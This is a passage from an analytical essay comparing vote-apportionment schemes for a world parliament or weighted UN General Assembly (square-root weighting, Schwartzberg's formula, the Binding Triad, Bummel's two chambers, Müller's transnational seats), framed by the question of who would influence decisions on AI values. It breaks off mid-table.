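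In another of Kirsch's models, borrowed from the physics of magnets, citizens tend to copy one another. As long as this tendency is weak, the fair weights are still proportional to the square root of population. Above a certain strength, they are proportional to population itself.

The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson reached similar results from the aim of maximising total welfare, in *On the Weights of Nations* (2006). In their model, a delegation's weight should equal what its citizens together can expect to gain when the decision goes their delegation's way. They divide each country into blocks of people who think alike, with different blocks independent of one another, and compare two cases:

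- If blocks have the same size everywhere, larger countries have more of them. With a million people per block, India has about 1,477 and France 67. Opinions partly cancel out across blocks, and the best weights follow the square root of population, so India gets 4.7 times France's weight.
- If every country has the same number of blocks, larger countries have larger blocks. With ten each, an Indian block has 148 million people and a French one 6.7 million. The cancelling is then equally strong in both countries, and the best weights are proportional to population, so India gets 22 times France's weight.

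The shuffled districts in Gelman and colleagues' simulation were equal-sized blocks, and they followed the square-root law. Real countries probably lie between the two cases. India has more regional parties, languages and religious communities than France, but it does not have 22 times as many independent bodies of opinion on a typical global question. The election data suggest most countries are much closer to the second case.

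Kirsch's result, like the welfare model of Koriyama and colleagues, also requires opinions in different countries to be independent, which is doubtful for countries that share a religion or an economic interest.

### When delegates vote individually

Square-root weighting corrects for a defect of bloc voting, in which a delegation casts all its votes for the majority at home and none for the minority. If delegates vote individually, much of this defect disappears, and so does the reason for the correction.

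In the union of two states with 36 million and 4 million people, strictly proportional seats would give the large state 36 delegates and the small state four. If the large state's delegates split as its citizens do, 19 vote for the proposal and 17 against. The small state's four delegates all vote against, so the proposal fails by 21 to 19, as the majority of citizens wanted.

Penrose's own calculation also supports seats in proportion to population if each delegate represents a separate constituency. With square-root weights, an assembly of 800 would have about 37 Indian delegates and eight French ones, so an Indian constituency would have about 40 million people and a French one 8.4 million. All delegates have one vote and equal power, so a citizen's power depends only on her chance of deciding the result in her constituency. If people vote independently and at random, a French citizen's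 chance is more than twice an Indian's. If they share opinions in the way that makes the chance inversely proportional to the constituency's population, it is almost five times an Indian's. Constituencies of equal size make the chances equal under either assumption, and they require seats in proportion to population.

Penrose's phrase "votes (or members)" obscures the difference between votes cast as a single block and members who vote independently. His derivation supports only the weighting of block votes.

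Dniestrzański concedes that the square root law does not quite suit a parliament of citizens' representatives. But he argues that as long as each state elects its own members, its seats can be treated as a single weighted vote, especially when national interests are at stake. This is reasonable for a vote on, say, how much each country pays into a common budget, but much less convincing for questions that divide people within every country, as many moral questions do.

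If China's delegates to a world parliament voted as a bloc and India's did not, Penrose's reasoning would support something like square-root weight for China and proportional weight for India. A treaty could not easily set different rules for the two, because a government that wanted more seats could get them just by telling a few of its delegates to dissent in public.

Penrose's argument assumes that each delegation follows the majority of its citizens. If a government instructs its delegates without regard to public opinion, an ordinary citizen has no chance of changing the delegates' votes, so no weight can give her the same power as a citizen of a democracy. Any case for limiting that government's weight would need a reason other than equal power for citizens.

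Square-root weighting is more relevant to a body in which each government casts its votes as a block, such as a General Assembly with weighted voting. Even there, the evidence on shared opinion within countries supports weighting votes by population raised to a power much closer to 1 than the square root's 0.5.

Dniestrzański offers a justification that does not depend on how people vote. Degressive proportionality requires only that the slope of votes against population on logarithmic axes be between 0 and 1. He has no reason to favour either end, so he takes the midpoint, and a constant slope of one half gives the square root. But averaging each country's equal share and its proportional share of the seats is at least as natural a compromise. It gives India about 9.2% of the votes, which is twice its share under the square root and close to its share under Bummel's plan.

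## Formulas that also count economic size

Some designers would base a country's votes on the average of three shares, adding economic size to population and equal membership. This would lower India's share of the votes from 9.2% to about 7.9% and raise the United States' share from 2.4% to 8.2%.

The idea goes back at least to October 1945, when a conference in Dublin, New Hampshire, proposed a world legislature in which representation would take account of "natural and industrial resources and other factors as well as population". Clark and Sohn later considered but rejected such factors for their reformed General Assembly. According to *The General Assembly*, they feared "uncertain and invidious distinctions" between countries. National income figures were also poor at the time, especially for developing countries.

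### Schwartzberg's three terms

The best-known formula of this kind is the work of an American political geographer. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, proposed that each member of the General Assembly cast a weighted vote of

W = (P + C + M) / 3,

where

- P is the country's percentage of the total population of UN members,
- C is its percentage of contributions to the regular UN budget, and
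- M is its percentage of the membership, which is the same for every country (0.524% with the 191 members of 2004, 0.518% with today's 193).

P represents democracy, C represents what Schwartzberg calls the capacity to be effective, and M represents the sovereign equality of states. He chose budget contributions for C because they are simple, objective and closely tied to national income. He wanted votes in the Assembly to have some relation to power outside it, because rich countries largely ignored the resolutions the majority passed.

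For the United States, the 2004 figures gave

(4.672 + 22.000 + 0.524) / 3 = 9.07%.

China had 4.5 times as many people but paid only 1.5% of the budget, so its weight was 7.67%. The smallest states had about 0.17% each.

C counts only dues that the UN has assessed and the country has paid, so a government can't buy votes with donations and loses votes if it withholds its dues. In a 2013 book, summarised by Oughton in *Main Points of Professor Joseph Schwartzberg's Transforming the United Nations System*, Schwartzberg goes further and suggests that a country that does not pay could lose its weighted vote. He also applies the three factors to a world parliament. In an example with 564 seats, the United States would get 57, China 55 and India 39, while 114 countries would get one each.

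Most states would lose voting share under the formula. Schwartzberg counted 158 of them, whose combined share would fall from 83% to 38%. He argued that they should accept this because 38% of an Assembly with real powers is worth more than 83% of one with almost none. That is a good argument for a state that expects to be on the winning side fairly often, but one that expects to lose may prefer a weak Assembly whose recommendations it doesn't have to follow.

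### Budget dues or GDP

In *The General Assembly*, Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff keep the formula but replace budget dues with a country's share of world GDP. They average two measures of GDP. One converts national incomes into dollars at market exchange rates, while the other uses purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for the lower cost of living in poorer countries. The average Indian income in 2017 was $1,976 by the first measure and $7,194 by the second. Including PPP therefore gives poorer countries more weight, and the three authors hoped this would reassure those countries that the formula was not biased against them.

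Their annex, *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*, gives the results for all 193 members with 2017 data. The chapter's table swaps the population shares of South Korea and Australia, but its final weights are correct. The last column of the table below uses the budget dues for 2019–2021 as C instead.

| Country | Population share (P) | GDP share | Share of UN dues | W with GDP as C | W with dues as C |
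|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.52% | 16.95% | 12.01% | 11.99% | 10.35% |
| United States | 4.35% | 19.98% | 22.00% | 8.28% | 8.96% |
| India | 17.89% | 5.40% | 0.83% | 7.94% | 6.41% |
| France | 0.90% | 2.77% | 4.43% | 1.39% | 1.95% |
| Nigeria | 2.55% | 0.68% | 0.25% | 1.25% | 1.11% |
| Tuvalu | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.001% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

Nauru, with even fewer economic resources than most small states, also has 0.17%, because nearly all of its weight comes from the membership term.

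India loses about a fifth of its weight if C measures dues instead of GDP. The UN reduces the dues of poor and heavily indebted countries, so India pays a share of the budget much smaller than its share of world GDP. If votes depended on dues, a discount meant to help poor countries would also reduce their votes, which is a good reason to prefer GDP.

Whether C measures dues or GDP also determines whether rich countries can block a decision that needs a two-thirds majority. In Schwartzberg's 2004 calculation, the 30 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them rich, had 40.7% of the votes. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, had 51.6%. Neither could reach two-thirds alone, and Schwartzberg expected this to make them compromise. In the newer data, the same 30 OECD countries have 34.3% of the votes if C measures dues, which is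 enough to block a decision, but only 28.5% if it measures GDP, so they would need allies.

Economic shares can change much faster than population shares. Japan's weight was about 7.3% in 2004 and would be 3.6% based on the 2019–2021 dues. China's share of the dues rose from 1.5% to 12.0% over the same period, which raised its weight by almost three percentage points even though its share of the world's population fell. Schwartzberg suggests recalculating the weights as often as every three years.

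The next table uses 2026 populations but still uses 2017 GDP shares. India's economy has grown faster than the world's since 2017, so India's weight would be somewhat higher with current GDP shares.

| Country | Average of P and M only | With GDP as a third term | Seats out of 800 | Weight of one resident (India = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 8.8% | 11.5% | 92 | 1.5 |
| United States | 2.4% | 8.2% | 66 | 4.4 |
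| India | 9.2% | 7.9% | 63 | 1 |
| Nigeria | 1.7% | 1.4% | 11 | 1.1 |
| France | 0.7% | 1.4% | 11 | 3.8 |
| Tuvalu | 0.26% | 0.17% | 1 | 3,400 |

If the formula averaged only population and membership, an American would have 1.1 times the weight of an Indian. The economic term raises this to 4.4 times. It also cuts Tuvalu's votes by a third, but Tuvalu's residents still have far more weight each than those of any other country in the table.

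Borders matter less here than in Bummel's plan, because only a third of the votes depend on how many states there are. On the 2017 data, the EU's 27 members would together have 12.1% of the votes, compared with about 7.7% if they were one country. To avoid discouraging states from merging, Schwartzberg would let those that do keep their separate weights for fifteen years.

### Giving population more weight over time

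Schwartzberg intended the equal average as a first step. After about fifteen years the Assembly might change the formula to (2P + 2C + M)/5, and after another fifteen or so to (3P + 2C + M)/6. He expected that rich countries would be less afraid of being outvoted once more of the populous ones were democracies. With GDP as C and the 2017 data, India's weight at the final step would be

(3 × 17.885 + 2 × 5.404 + 0.518) / 6 = 10.8%.

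| Formula | Measure of C | China | United States | India | Smallest states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (P + C + M)/3 | GDP | 12.0% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 0.17% |
| (2P + 2C + M)/5 | GDP | 14.3% | 9.8% | 9.4% | 0.10% |
| (3P + 2C + M)/6 | GDP | 15.0% | 8.9% | 10.8% | 0.09% |
| (P + C + M)/3 | Dues | 10.3% | 9.0% | 6.4% | 0.17% |
| (2P + 2C + M)/5 | Dues | 12.3% | 10.6% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| (3P + 2C + M)/6 | Dues | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.3% | 0.09% |

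India overtakes the United States at the final step if C measures GDP, but not if it measures dues.

The steps reduce the influence of wealth less than they appear to. The economic term starts at a third of the total, rises to two-fifths and then returns to a third. Population reaches one half only because the membership term, which treats all states equally, falls from a third to a sixth. If C is GDP, the combined vote of the three largest countries would also rise from 28.2% to 33.5% at the second step, just enough to block a two-thirds decision.

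Small states could probably prevent this. A country loses from the first change exactly when its weight is below the average of 1/193. On the 2017 data with GDP as C, 160 countries are below that average, and together they have about 40% of the votes. Schwartzberg would require two-thirds for a new formula, so these countries could block the change. A treaty that set the later steps in advance would prevent them from doing so, but small states would find it harder to sign.

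### The IMF and UN staff posts

Governments already use formulas with an economic term. At the IMF, each member has a *quota*, which here means its financial subscription and not a voting threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that a member's share of the quotas broadly reflects its weight in the world economy. Most votes follow these subscriptions. The remaining 5.502% are *basic votes*, which the 191 members listed by the IMF share equally. A country's share of the votes is therefore about

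0.945 × its share of the quotas + 0.029%.

The United States has 17.43% of the quotas and 16.5% of the votes. China has about 6.1% of the votes. India has 2.75% of the quotas and 2.63% of the votes, according to BharatNotes' study notes, *global financial institutions*. Population does not directly affect these shares.

*IMF Voting Reform* (Woodward 2007) reports that basic votes fell from 11.3% to 2.1% of the total because quotas grew 37-fold after 1944 while the number of members only quadrupled. Members later fixed basic votes at their present percentage. Schwartzberg's M is also a fixed percentage, so economic growth could not reduce it in the same way.

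IMF quotas also adjust slowly to economic change. Increases need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block them alone. China has 6.1% of the votes, little more than a third of its GDP share in the 2017 data, even though the IMF, like Schwartzberg, aims to count economic size. A formula that updated automatically would have raised China's share without needing the consent of the countries whose shares fell.

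The 85% rule has a drawback even for the largest member. Woodward cites an estimate that the United States had 20.4% of the voting power in the IMF's Board of Governors with 17.1% of the votes. But *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites earlier research by Leech showing that American power declines steeply as the required majority rises. At 85%, the United States can block almost anything, but so can many coalitions of other members, which makes it harder for anyone to get a decision passed.

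The UN combines Schwartzberg's three factors to decide roughly how many of its professional staff should come from each country. According to a 2018 report by the UN Secretary-General, the rule was originally based only on contributions, and a resolution of December 1962 added membership and population. The Assembly then changed the weights several times until 1988, when it set them at 55% for contributions, 40% for membership and 5% for population. The UN treats the result as the middle of a range and rates each country as underrepresented, within range or overrepresented. The system covers about 3,600 posts, according to *geographical diversity*, a section of the UN's recruitment manual.

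The table applies each rule's weights to the same 2017 populations and 2019–2021 dues, except that Schwartzberg's formula uses GDP and the IMF row shows actual votes.

| Rule | Weight of population | Weight of economy or dues | Weight of membership | United States | China | India | Smallest members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartzberg's first formula | 33% | 33% | 33% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 7.9% | 0.17% |
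| UN staff posts (1988 weights) | 5% | 55% | 40% | 12.5% | 7.7% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| IMF votes | 0% | 94.5% | 5.5% | 16.5% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 0.03% |

The staff rule shows that an Assembly with equal votes can agree to count contributions and population. But it is a weak precedent for a parliament, because UN officials work for the organisation and do not vote on behalf of their home countries. The rule also gives population very little weight, so India would do much worse under it than under Schwartzberg's formula.

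### Whether those who pay should have more votes

Schwartzberg's case for counting financial contributions begins with the UN budget. Members of the US Congress complained that their country paid 25% of the regular budget and had one vote, the same as countries that paid 0.001%. They used this to demand lower dues, and the UN reduced the American share to 22%. If paying brought votes, rich countries would have a reason to pay in full. Late payment is a problem for the UN, and Oughton reports that in 2007 members left 12.6% of the regular budget and 86% of the peacekeeping budget unpaid.

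The obvious objection is that democracies do not give citizens extra votes for paying more tax. Schwartzberg's own proposal for funding the UN strengthens this objection. He would charge every country 0.1% of its national income, so Americans would pay more dollars than Indians but the same fraction of their income, and it is hard to say that they would be sacrificing more. The extra votes also would not go to the people who paid most. A poor American would have 4.4 times the weight of an Indian millionaire, because the formula counts the wealth of a person's compatriots rather than her own.

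Defenders can answer that a citizen who refuses to pay tax can go to prison, whereas a new world parliament could not stop a state from withholding its dues or leaving. This makes the parliament more like a voluntary association, whose largest funders usually expect some control. That is a good argument for giving funders a say, but only over money. The parliament could require a separate majority of contributors to pass the budget, without giving rich countries more votes on everything else.

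Schwartzberg also argues that decisions mean little unless the countries able to carry them out accept them. This seems true of the General Assembly, but it is less clear that the formula would solve the problem. It would give the United States 8.2% of the votes instead of the 4.2% based on population, and neither share is close to a veto. A government that intended to ignore a decision would probably still ignore it after losing with 8.2%. The argument works better for rich countries as a group, but with GDP as C they would fall short of the third of votes they need to block important decisions. GDP is also only a rough measure of whose cooperation matters on a given question, including questions about AI.

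The main objection is that the formula treats people as less important because they live in poor countries. Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff acknowledge the view that giving the rich a bigger voice because they have more money is "fundamentally unjust", but support the formula as a compromise. Giving richer countries more votes has led to large disparities in the IMF. Woodward calculated in 2007 that developed countries had 15% of the world's people and 60.4% of the IMF's votes. Luxembourg, with half a million people, had twice as many votes as Ethiopia, with 70 million.

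Woodward attributes part of the problem to the IMF's use of one number to set what a country pays in, how much it can borrow and how many votes it has. He recommends separating the three and basing votes on the square root of population. A world parliament could make the same separation, and the case for it is stronger there. The IMF's largest subscribers can argue that they are voting on how to lend their own money, but a parliament's decision about what AI systems may refuse to do would affect an Ethiopian as much as a Luxembourger.

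Schwartzberg replied to democratic critics partly by pointing out that his formula would help democracies. By his 2004 calculation, countries that Freedom House rated as "free" would have gone from 46.1% of the votes to 60.7%. But this gain depended on which countries were rich. China's weight has since risen from 7.7% to as much as 12%, though the formula's treatment of democracy hasn't changed. Anyone who wants to give democracies more votes would do better to argue for that directly.

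Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff worry instead that a country could seek votes by increasing its population or GDP faster than the rest of the world, whatever the environmental damage. This is a minor concern. If India's share of world GDP rose by a tenth, from 5.4% to 5.9%, its share of the votes would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points, and governments already have much better reasons to want growth.

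A designer who accepts some link between money and votes can still weaken it. Manno tried weights based on the square root or cube root of a country's dues. In the 2019–2021 budget, the United States paid 26 times as much as India and 22,000 times as much as Tuvalu. Under the square-root formula, the United States would have about five times India's votes and 148 times Tuvalu's. India has four times the population of the United States, so reducing the effect of wealth in this way does not help much if the formula leaves population out.

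## Two chambers and double majorities

Schwartzberg's formula combines population, budget contributions and membership into one number, so a proposal with little support on one measure can make up for it on another. Designers can instead require a separate majority on each measure. A rule that requires two, such as a majority of states and a majority of population, is a *double majority*. It lets small states keep equal votes but prevents them from passing a proposal on their own, because they lack a majority of the population.

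### One vote counted twice, or two votes

A single body can apply several tests to the same vote. Each government votes once, and officials count the result by states, by population or by money. If India's government votes no, the population count records all 1.48 billion Indians as opposed, including those who support the proposal.

In a world parliament with two chambers, India's government would have one vote in the chamber of states, while India's members of the people's chamber would vote separately and could disagree with the government and with one another. Bummel wants a second chamber for this reason. He argues that a government delegate cannot reflect the range of opinion in a democracy, so population should count through an elected body rather than through a weight on the government's vote.

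The choice matters most for the largest countries. If a decision needs the support of countries with two-thirds of the world's people, the governments of India and China can block it together. In a people's chamber with strictly proportional seats, the two countries could block it only if nearly all of their delegates voted against it. But a government that controls its delegates can vote the same way in both chambers, so for that country the second vote mostly repeats the first.

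The legal scholars Posner and Sykes (2014), as quoted in *Lit review of some international organisations*, describe another option, which groups states with similar interests into separate bodies that must each approve a resolution. None of the main designs for a world parliament divides states this way, but a test based on budget contributions has a similar effect for rich countries.

### The EU Council's rule

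The best-known working example of a double majority is the Council of the EU, where ministers vote on behalf of their governments. Most decisions need the support of at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Many laws also need the European Parliament's approval, so the EU combines a double majority with a second chamber.

The population figures in Müller (2024), *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP*, show which EU members can block a decision. To block on population, opponents must represent more than 35% of the EU's population and, under the EU treaty, include at least four members. Germany and France together have 33.8%. Italy would bring them to 47%, but they would still need a fourth member, which could be as small as Malta. The 13 smallest members can block on the count of states, with only 9.5% of the population.

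At the UN, the same percentages would require 107 of 193 states, so 87 states could block a decision. The 87 least populous members have about 200 million people, 2.4% of the world's population. India and China together have almost exactly 35% of the members' combined population, so whether they could block a decision might depend on details such as whether Hong Kong is included in China's count. The EU's requirement that at least four members join in blocking would hardly restrain them, since they would need only two partners among the other 191 countries. An equivalent minimum in proportion to the UN's membership would be 29.

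### The Binding Triad

Richard Hudson, a journalist who covered the UN for 20 years before running the Center for War/Peace Studies in New York, proposed the *Binding Triad*. A General Assembly resolution would bind all members if it passed three tests, winning enough support by number of states, by population and by contributions to the UN. The UN would stay out of countries' internal affairs and have no armed forces of its own, and the World Court would settle doubtful cases. Hudson's film about the plan includes scenes from three weekend trials with UN diplomats.

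Descriptions of the plan differ on how much support a decision needs. Silva (1990), in *Binding Triad, Anyone?*, gives the threshold as two-thirds on each count. The Foreign Service Journal (2006) describes three simple majorities, and Bummel gives two-thirds of states with simple majorities of population and contributions. Silva was reviewing Hudson's own film, so two-thirds on each count is probably what Hudson proposed at the time. The other descriptions may reflect a later version or a simplification.

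The table shows the smallest group of countries that could block a decision on each count if all 193 members voted. For the count of states, any 65 or 97 members could block, so the table shows the least populous ones. The contribution figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), which sets the dues for 2025–2027.

| Count | If two-thirds must approve | If a simple majority must approve |
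|---|---|---|
| States | The 65 least populous, with 0.94% of the world's people | The 97 least populous, with 3.4% |
| Population | India and China, with about 35% | The seven most populous countries, with about 51% |
| Contributions | The United States and China, with 42.0% | Four countries, such as the United States, China, Japan and Germany, with 54.6% |

With two-thirds thresholds, China needs only one partner to block a decision, either India on population or the United States on contributions. The United States could also block without China by joining Japan and Germany, since the three pay 34.6% of the budget, although they have about 7% of the world's people. India is in a weaker position because it pays just 1.1%. Without China, it would need the next five most populous countries to block on population.

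Two real cases show how much the thresholds matter. In 2018, 189 members voted for a General Assembly resolution against the American embargo on Cuba, and only the United States and Israel voted against it. Those two pay 22.6% of the current budget, so the resolution would have passed under every version of the Triad. About nine in ten UN members have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but the United States, China, India and Pakistan have not, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. These five have about 44% of the world's people and pay 45% of the budget. If ratifying counted as a yes vote, the treaty would pass if the Triad required simple majorities of people and contributions, but fail if it required two-thirds. The stricter rule looks reasonable here, since a test ban that most of the large nuclear powers reject would be very hard to enforce.

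The pairs that can block also change over time. In 2003, Japan paid 20.6% of the budget and China 1.5%, according to Schwartzberg, so Japan was the United States' natural partner in blocking. India and China may also lose their combined power to block on population. If their populations keep changing at present rates and the world's population grows by about 0.8% a year, their combined share will fall below a third in roughly a decade.

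A treaty would also have to specify which contributions count. Under the United Nations' 2025 peacekeeping rates, the United States and China together owe 49.94%, so with one other large contributor, such as France, they could block even a simple majority. Counting only money already paid would reward prompt payment, but it could also shift power quickly. Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a UN spokesman thanked China for paying its regular dues in full, more than $685 million. The article's full title refers to the United States as both the biggest contributor and the biggest defaulter. If the United States paid nothing during the counting period and everyone else paid in full, China's share of regular dues paid would rise to 25.6%, and it could block a two-thirds decision with Japan alone.

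No single country can block the Triad at a two-thirds threshold, because a veto requires a share above 33.3%. At a four-fifths threshold, a share above 20% would be enough, and both the United States (22%) and China (20.004%) would have a veto on contributions. The United States already has such a veto at the IMF. Mohseni-Cheraghlou (2022), in *Inequality starts at the top*, proposes capping each country's economic weight at the IMF and the World Bank so that no member can block decisions alone. Decisions there would also need a second majority, either of member states or of population, which would let poorer countries stop policies that harm them.

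### Bummel's two assemblies

Under Bummel's 2018 plan, a binding law would need the approval of both the General Assembly and a World Parliamentary Assembly. Each government would have one vote in the General Assembly. The World Parliamentary Assembly would have up to 800 delegates, with two seats per country and the rest shared out by population. At first, each chamber would need a majority of three-quarters or even four-fifths to approve a law. Decisions with budgetary or economic significance would also need the support of governments that together pay two-thirds of the budget. A law would fail if a quarter of national parliaments objected within nine months.

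The next table lists the smallest groups that could stop a law at each stage, assuming that each country's delegates all vote the same way.

| Stage | Approval needed | Smallest blocking group | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Three-quarters | The 49 least populous states | 0.4% |
| General Assembly | Four-fifths | The 39 least populous states | 0.2% |
| Parliamentary assembly | Three-quarters | The six most populous countries | about 48% |
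| Parliamentary assembly | Four-fifths | India, China and the United States | 39% |
| Contributions, for economic decisions | Two-thirds | The United States and China | 21% |
| National parliaments | No objection from a quarter | The parliaments of the 49 least populous states | 0.4% |

The second chamber prevents the 129 least populous states from passing a law alone, as it was designed to do. It does not stop small groups of states from blocking laws, and the high thresholds make blocking easier. The least populous states that could block a decision have 78 million people between them at a two-thirds threshold, and fewer than 15 million at four-fifths.

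Those 39 states would rarely agree on anything by themselves, but a major power could get them to vote together. Schwartzberg observes that major powers often use bribes or threats to win the votes of small states. A large country that wanted to stop a law would need 64 other states under a two-thirds rule but only 38 under a four-fifths rule. The higher threshold therefore makes a veto easier to obtain, mainly for countries with the means to bribe or threaten others. Using a lower threshold in the General Assembly and keeping the higher one only in the people's chamber would reduce this problem.

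Schwartzberg doubts that two chambers would work. A chamber based mainly on population would give great power to a few countries, some of them undemocratic, and he could not imagine the United States, the other Western powers or Japan accepting it. Bummel's plan partly answers this objection. Its base seats roughly halve the shares of India and China, and rich countries get a contributions test, though only for some decisions. The plan does not say who decides whether a law is economically significant enough to trigger the test. Almost any law costs somebody money, so governments with large contributions would have a reason to claim that nearly every law qualifies.

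### A third house

Martin describes a world parliament with three houses in the draft Constitution for the Federation of Earth. The House of Peoples has 1,000 members from districts of equal population. The House of Nations has one, two or three members for each nation, depending on population. The House of Counselors has 200 members and is meant to represent the good of humanity as a whole. Students and faculty in 20 world regions nominate the candidates, and the other two houses elect ten from each region.

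The three houses often vote in joint session, which favors the House of Peoples. If today's 193 UN members formed the House of Nations, it would have between 193 and 579 members. The House of Peoples would then have between 56% and 72% of the votes in a joint session, enough to outvote the other two houses together. It would also have the larger say in electing the Counselors. India's about 178 district members would count for far more than its three members in the House of Nations. Tuvalu would have one member in the House of Nations and only a tiny part of a district, so it would lose the protection of a separate House of Nations vote in a joint session.

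The draft also leaves open which nations belong. Martin names Palestine, the Kurds and Puerto Rico as possible additions, and this flexibility could give peoples without a state a voice they don't get through UN membership. But whoever admits new nations can change the majority in the House of Nations, so disputes over recognition would also be about voting power.

### What another test costs

Each additional test protects people who might lose under the others. The count of states protects small countries, the population count protects populous ones, and the contributions test protects those who pay. But because a proposal must pass every test, each added test also gives opponents another way to block it.

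Requiring more than one majority makes proposals harder to pass. As a rough illustration, if all 193 governments voted yes or no at random, a proposal would win a simple majority of states half the time. It would win majorities of both states and population about 30% of the time, and all three of Hudson's counts a little over 20% of the time. Adding the contributions count lowers the chance by less than one might expect because China weighs heavily in both population and contributions. These figures are not forecasts, because real governments negotiate before they vote. Those negotiations would still be harder, because sponsors would have to satisfy more groups, and each group could demand concessions in return for its consent.

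Bummel makes a similar complaint about the consensus rule in today's treaty negotiations, which lets one party block a decision or exert undue influence on its content. He also cites a simulation in which people shared a natural resource over several generations. They nearly always exhausted it when each person decided individually, but kept it at a sustainable level when a majority vote decided for everyone. This is a good argument for letting majorities bind minorities, but a much weaker one for a four-fifths threshold, because a fifth of the voters could then block a collective decision and leave everyone acting alone.

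Whether blocking a law is harmful depends on what happens without it. If countries are managing well by themselves, blocking one may do no damage. If they are overfishing the same ocean, each failed vote benefits those who profit from the overfishing. Bummel's *enhanced cooperation*, borrowed from the EU, partly solves this by letting a group of willing countries adopt a law for themselves. It works when cooperation among some countries is useful and those who stay out can't undo the benefit.

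Merging some of the counts again would also reduce the number of vetoes. In 2004 Schwartzberg proposed that a binding resolution should need two-thirds of the votes under his three-part formula and the support of countries with a majority of the population. With the 2025–2027 dues, no four countries would have the third of the weighted votes needed to block. Two governments could not stop a resolution under this proposal, although they could under Hudson's two-thirds version.

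He later gave up some of that advantage in a note for World Federalist Movement – Canada, where he kept the requirement of two-thirds of the member states and added requirements based on population and weighted voting. This again lets the 65 least populous states block a resolution. He claimed that the Assembly could adopt this scheme without amending the UN Charter. That seems doubtful, because the Charter mostly limits the Assembly to recommendations, and a state that voted against a resolution could reasonably deny that the Assembly had the power to bind it.

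*Voting Rules in International Organizations* argues that the difficulty is more intellectual than political, since it is hard to design any rule that allows efficient decisions and also protects members' legitimate interests. It suggests *quadratic voting*, in which a voter can buy extra votes at a cost equal to the square of the number bought. One vote costs one unit and ten cost 100, so a country can defend what it cares about most without having a veto on everything. But if countries paid in money, rich ones could buy more votes, and if they paid from a fixed allowance of credits, someone would have to decide how many credits India and Tuvalu should each get, which is the original apportionment problem.

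### Equal votes for parties

Müller's proposal for the European Parliament serves two principles in one chamber without adding another veto. Small states would keep their extra seats, but those seats would no longer affect the balance between political parties.

That balance matters because members of the European Parliament work mainly in transnational groups. A party that does well in small countries can win more seats than a party with more votes. Germany's Constitutional Court noted in 2009 that a narrow majority of members might therefore not represent a majority of voters. Müller nevertheless defends the extra seats, arguing that a small country needs enough members to represent its main national parties, since these parties connect its political debate with the European one.

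His solution, *proportional completion*, uses extra seats that belong to no country. Voters choose between transnational lists as well as between national candidates, and the parliament fills its seats as follows:

1. Each country fills its own seats as it does now, and these results are final.
2. The parliament sets aside the seats won by national parties that belong to no transnational party. It divides all the others, including the extra seats, between the transnational parties in proportion to their votes across the EU.
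3. Each party subtracts the national seats it has already won from its total and fills the remainder from its transnational list.

In Müller's example, a parliament has 180 national and 20 transnational seats. Party A gets 35% of the vote and 56 national seats, while party B gets 33% and 60 seats. National parties without a transnational partner hold 15 seats, which leaves 185 to divide. By vote share, A is entitled to 65 of these and B to 61, so A receives nine transnational seats and B receives one. A then has more seats than B, and no country loses any.

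The method fails with only seven transnational seats, because B's 60 national seats are already more than its share of the total. B keeps the surplus, which Müller calls "overhang" seats, and finishes with 60 seats to A's 59. Müller estimates from the 2014 and 2019 elections that between a tenth and a seventh of all seats must be transnational, or 75 to 100 in a parliament of 751. The Parliament proposed only 28 in 2022, and it would have divided them by a separate vote without correcting the national results.

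The necessary number follows from how much the national seats favour a party. If a party has a share s of N national seats and a share v of the votes, it has no surplus when

v × (N + Q) ≥ s × N, or Q/N ≥ s/v − 1,

where Q is the number of transnational seats. In the example, B has 36.4% of the 165 national seats held by transnational parties and 33% of the votes, so Q must be at least 17.

A world parliament would probably need more, because its seats would favour small countries more strongly. Suppose a party wins 40% of the vote in the 129 least populous countries and 20% elsewhere, with the same turnout everywhere. It would have about 21.8% of the world's votes but 27.4% of the 800 national seats under Bummel's formula. Correcting this would take about 205 worldwide seats, bringing the total to roughly 1,000, which is above the UNPA Campaign's upper limit of 900. If the assembly had to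 stay at 800, the worldwide seats would replace about half of the 414 allocated by population, and India's national seats would fall from 76 to about 40. If each country had one base seat, about 100 worldwide seats on top of the 800 would be enough.

Müller hopes that completion would make a bargain possible, in which large states accept fewer national seats because their citizens' votes count equally in deciding the strength of the parties. He suggests allocating the national seats by the square root of population, with a minimum of six per state, which would cut Germany from 96 to 68. A similar bargain in a world parliament would give an Indian and a Tuvaluan the same influence over the balance between socialists and conservatives, while Tuvalu would keep its own delegates. It would help India less on questions that divided countries rather than parties, because its delegation would still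 be small.

The method would be hard to put into practice. Citizens in nearly every country would have to vote directly for worldwide lists, so it could not start with delegates chosen by national parliaments. It would also need transnational parties that people recognise, and an election authority able to check results in countries without free elections. Without such an authority, a government could report an enormous vote for its own party and collect worldwide seats for it. If China's Communist Party ran its own list and claimed 17% of the world's votes, completion would entitle it to 170 of 1,000 seats, instead of the 73 that China has under Bummel's formula.

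Müller's rules would deny those extra seats to a party without transnational partners, but one small ally abroad might be enough to get around them. A world parliament could require significant support in several regions, much as Bummel's plan recognises a political group only if it has at least 25 delegates from three regions. Votes from unfree elections would still count towards the worldwide total, so the authority would need the power to exclude results it could not verify. Citizens of the affected countries would then lose their influence over the worldwide seats through no fault of their own.

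## Each scheme's effect on who influences AI values

If a world parliament voted on AI values, India could have from 0.5% to 17.8% of the votes, and the United States from 0.5% to 8.2%. The table compares five schemes using 2026 populations. The last column also uses the 2017 shares of world GDP in *Voting Shares in a Reformed General Assembly*.

| Share of votes (%) | Equal votes | Population | 800 seats, two base seats each | Square root | Schwartzberg's formula (2017 GDP) |
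|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.52 | 17.8 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| China | 0.52 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 11.5 |
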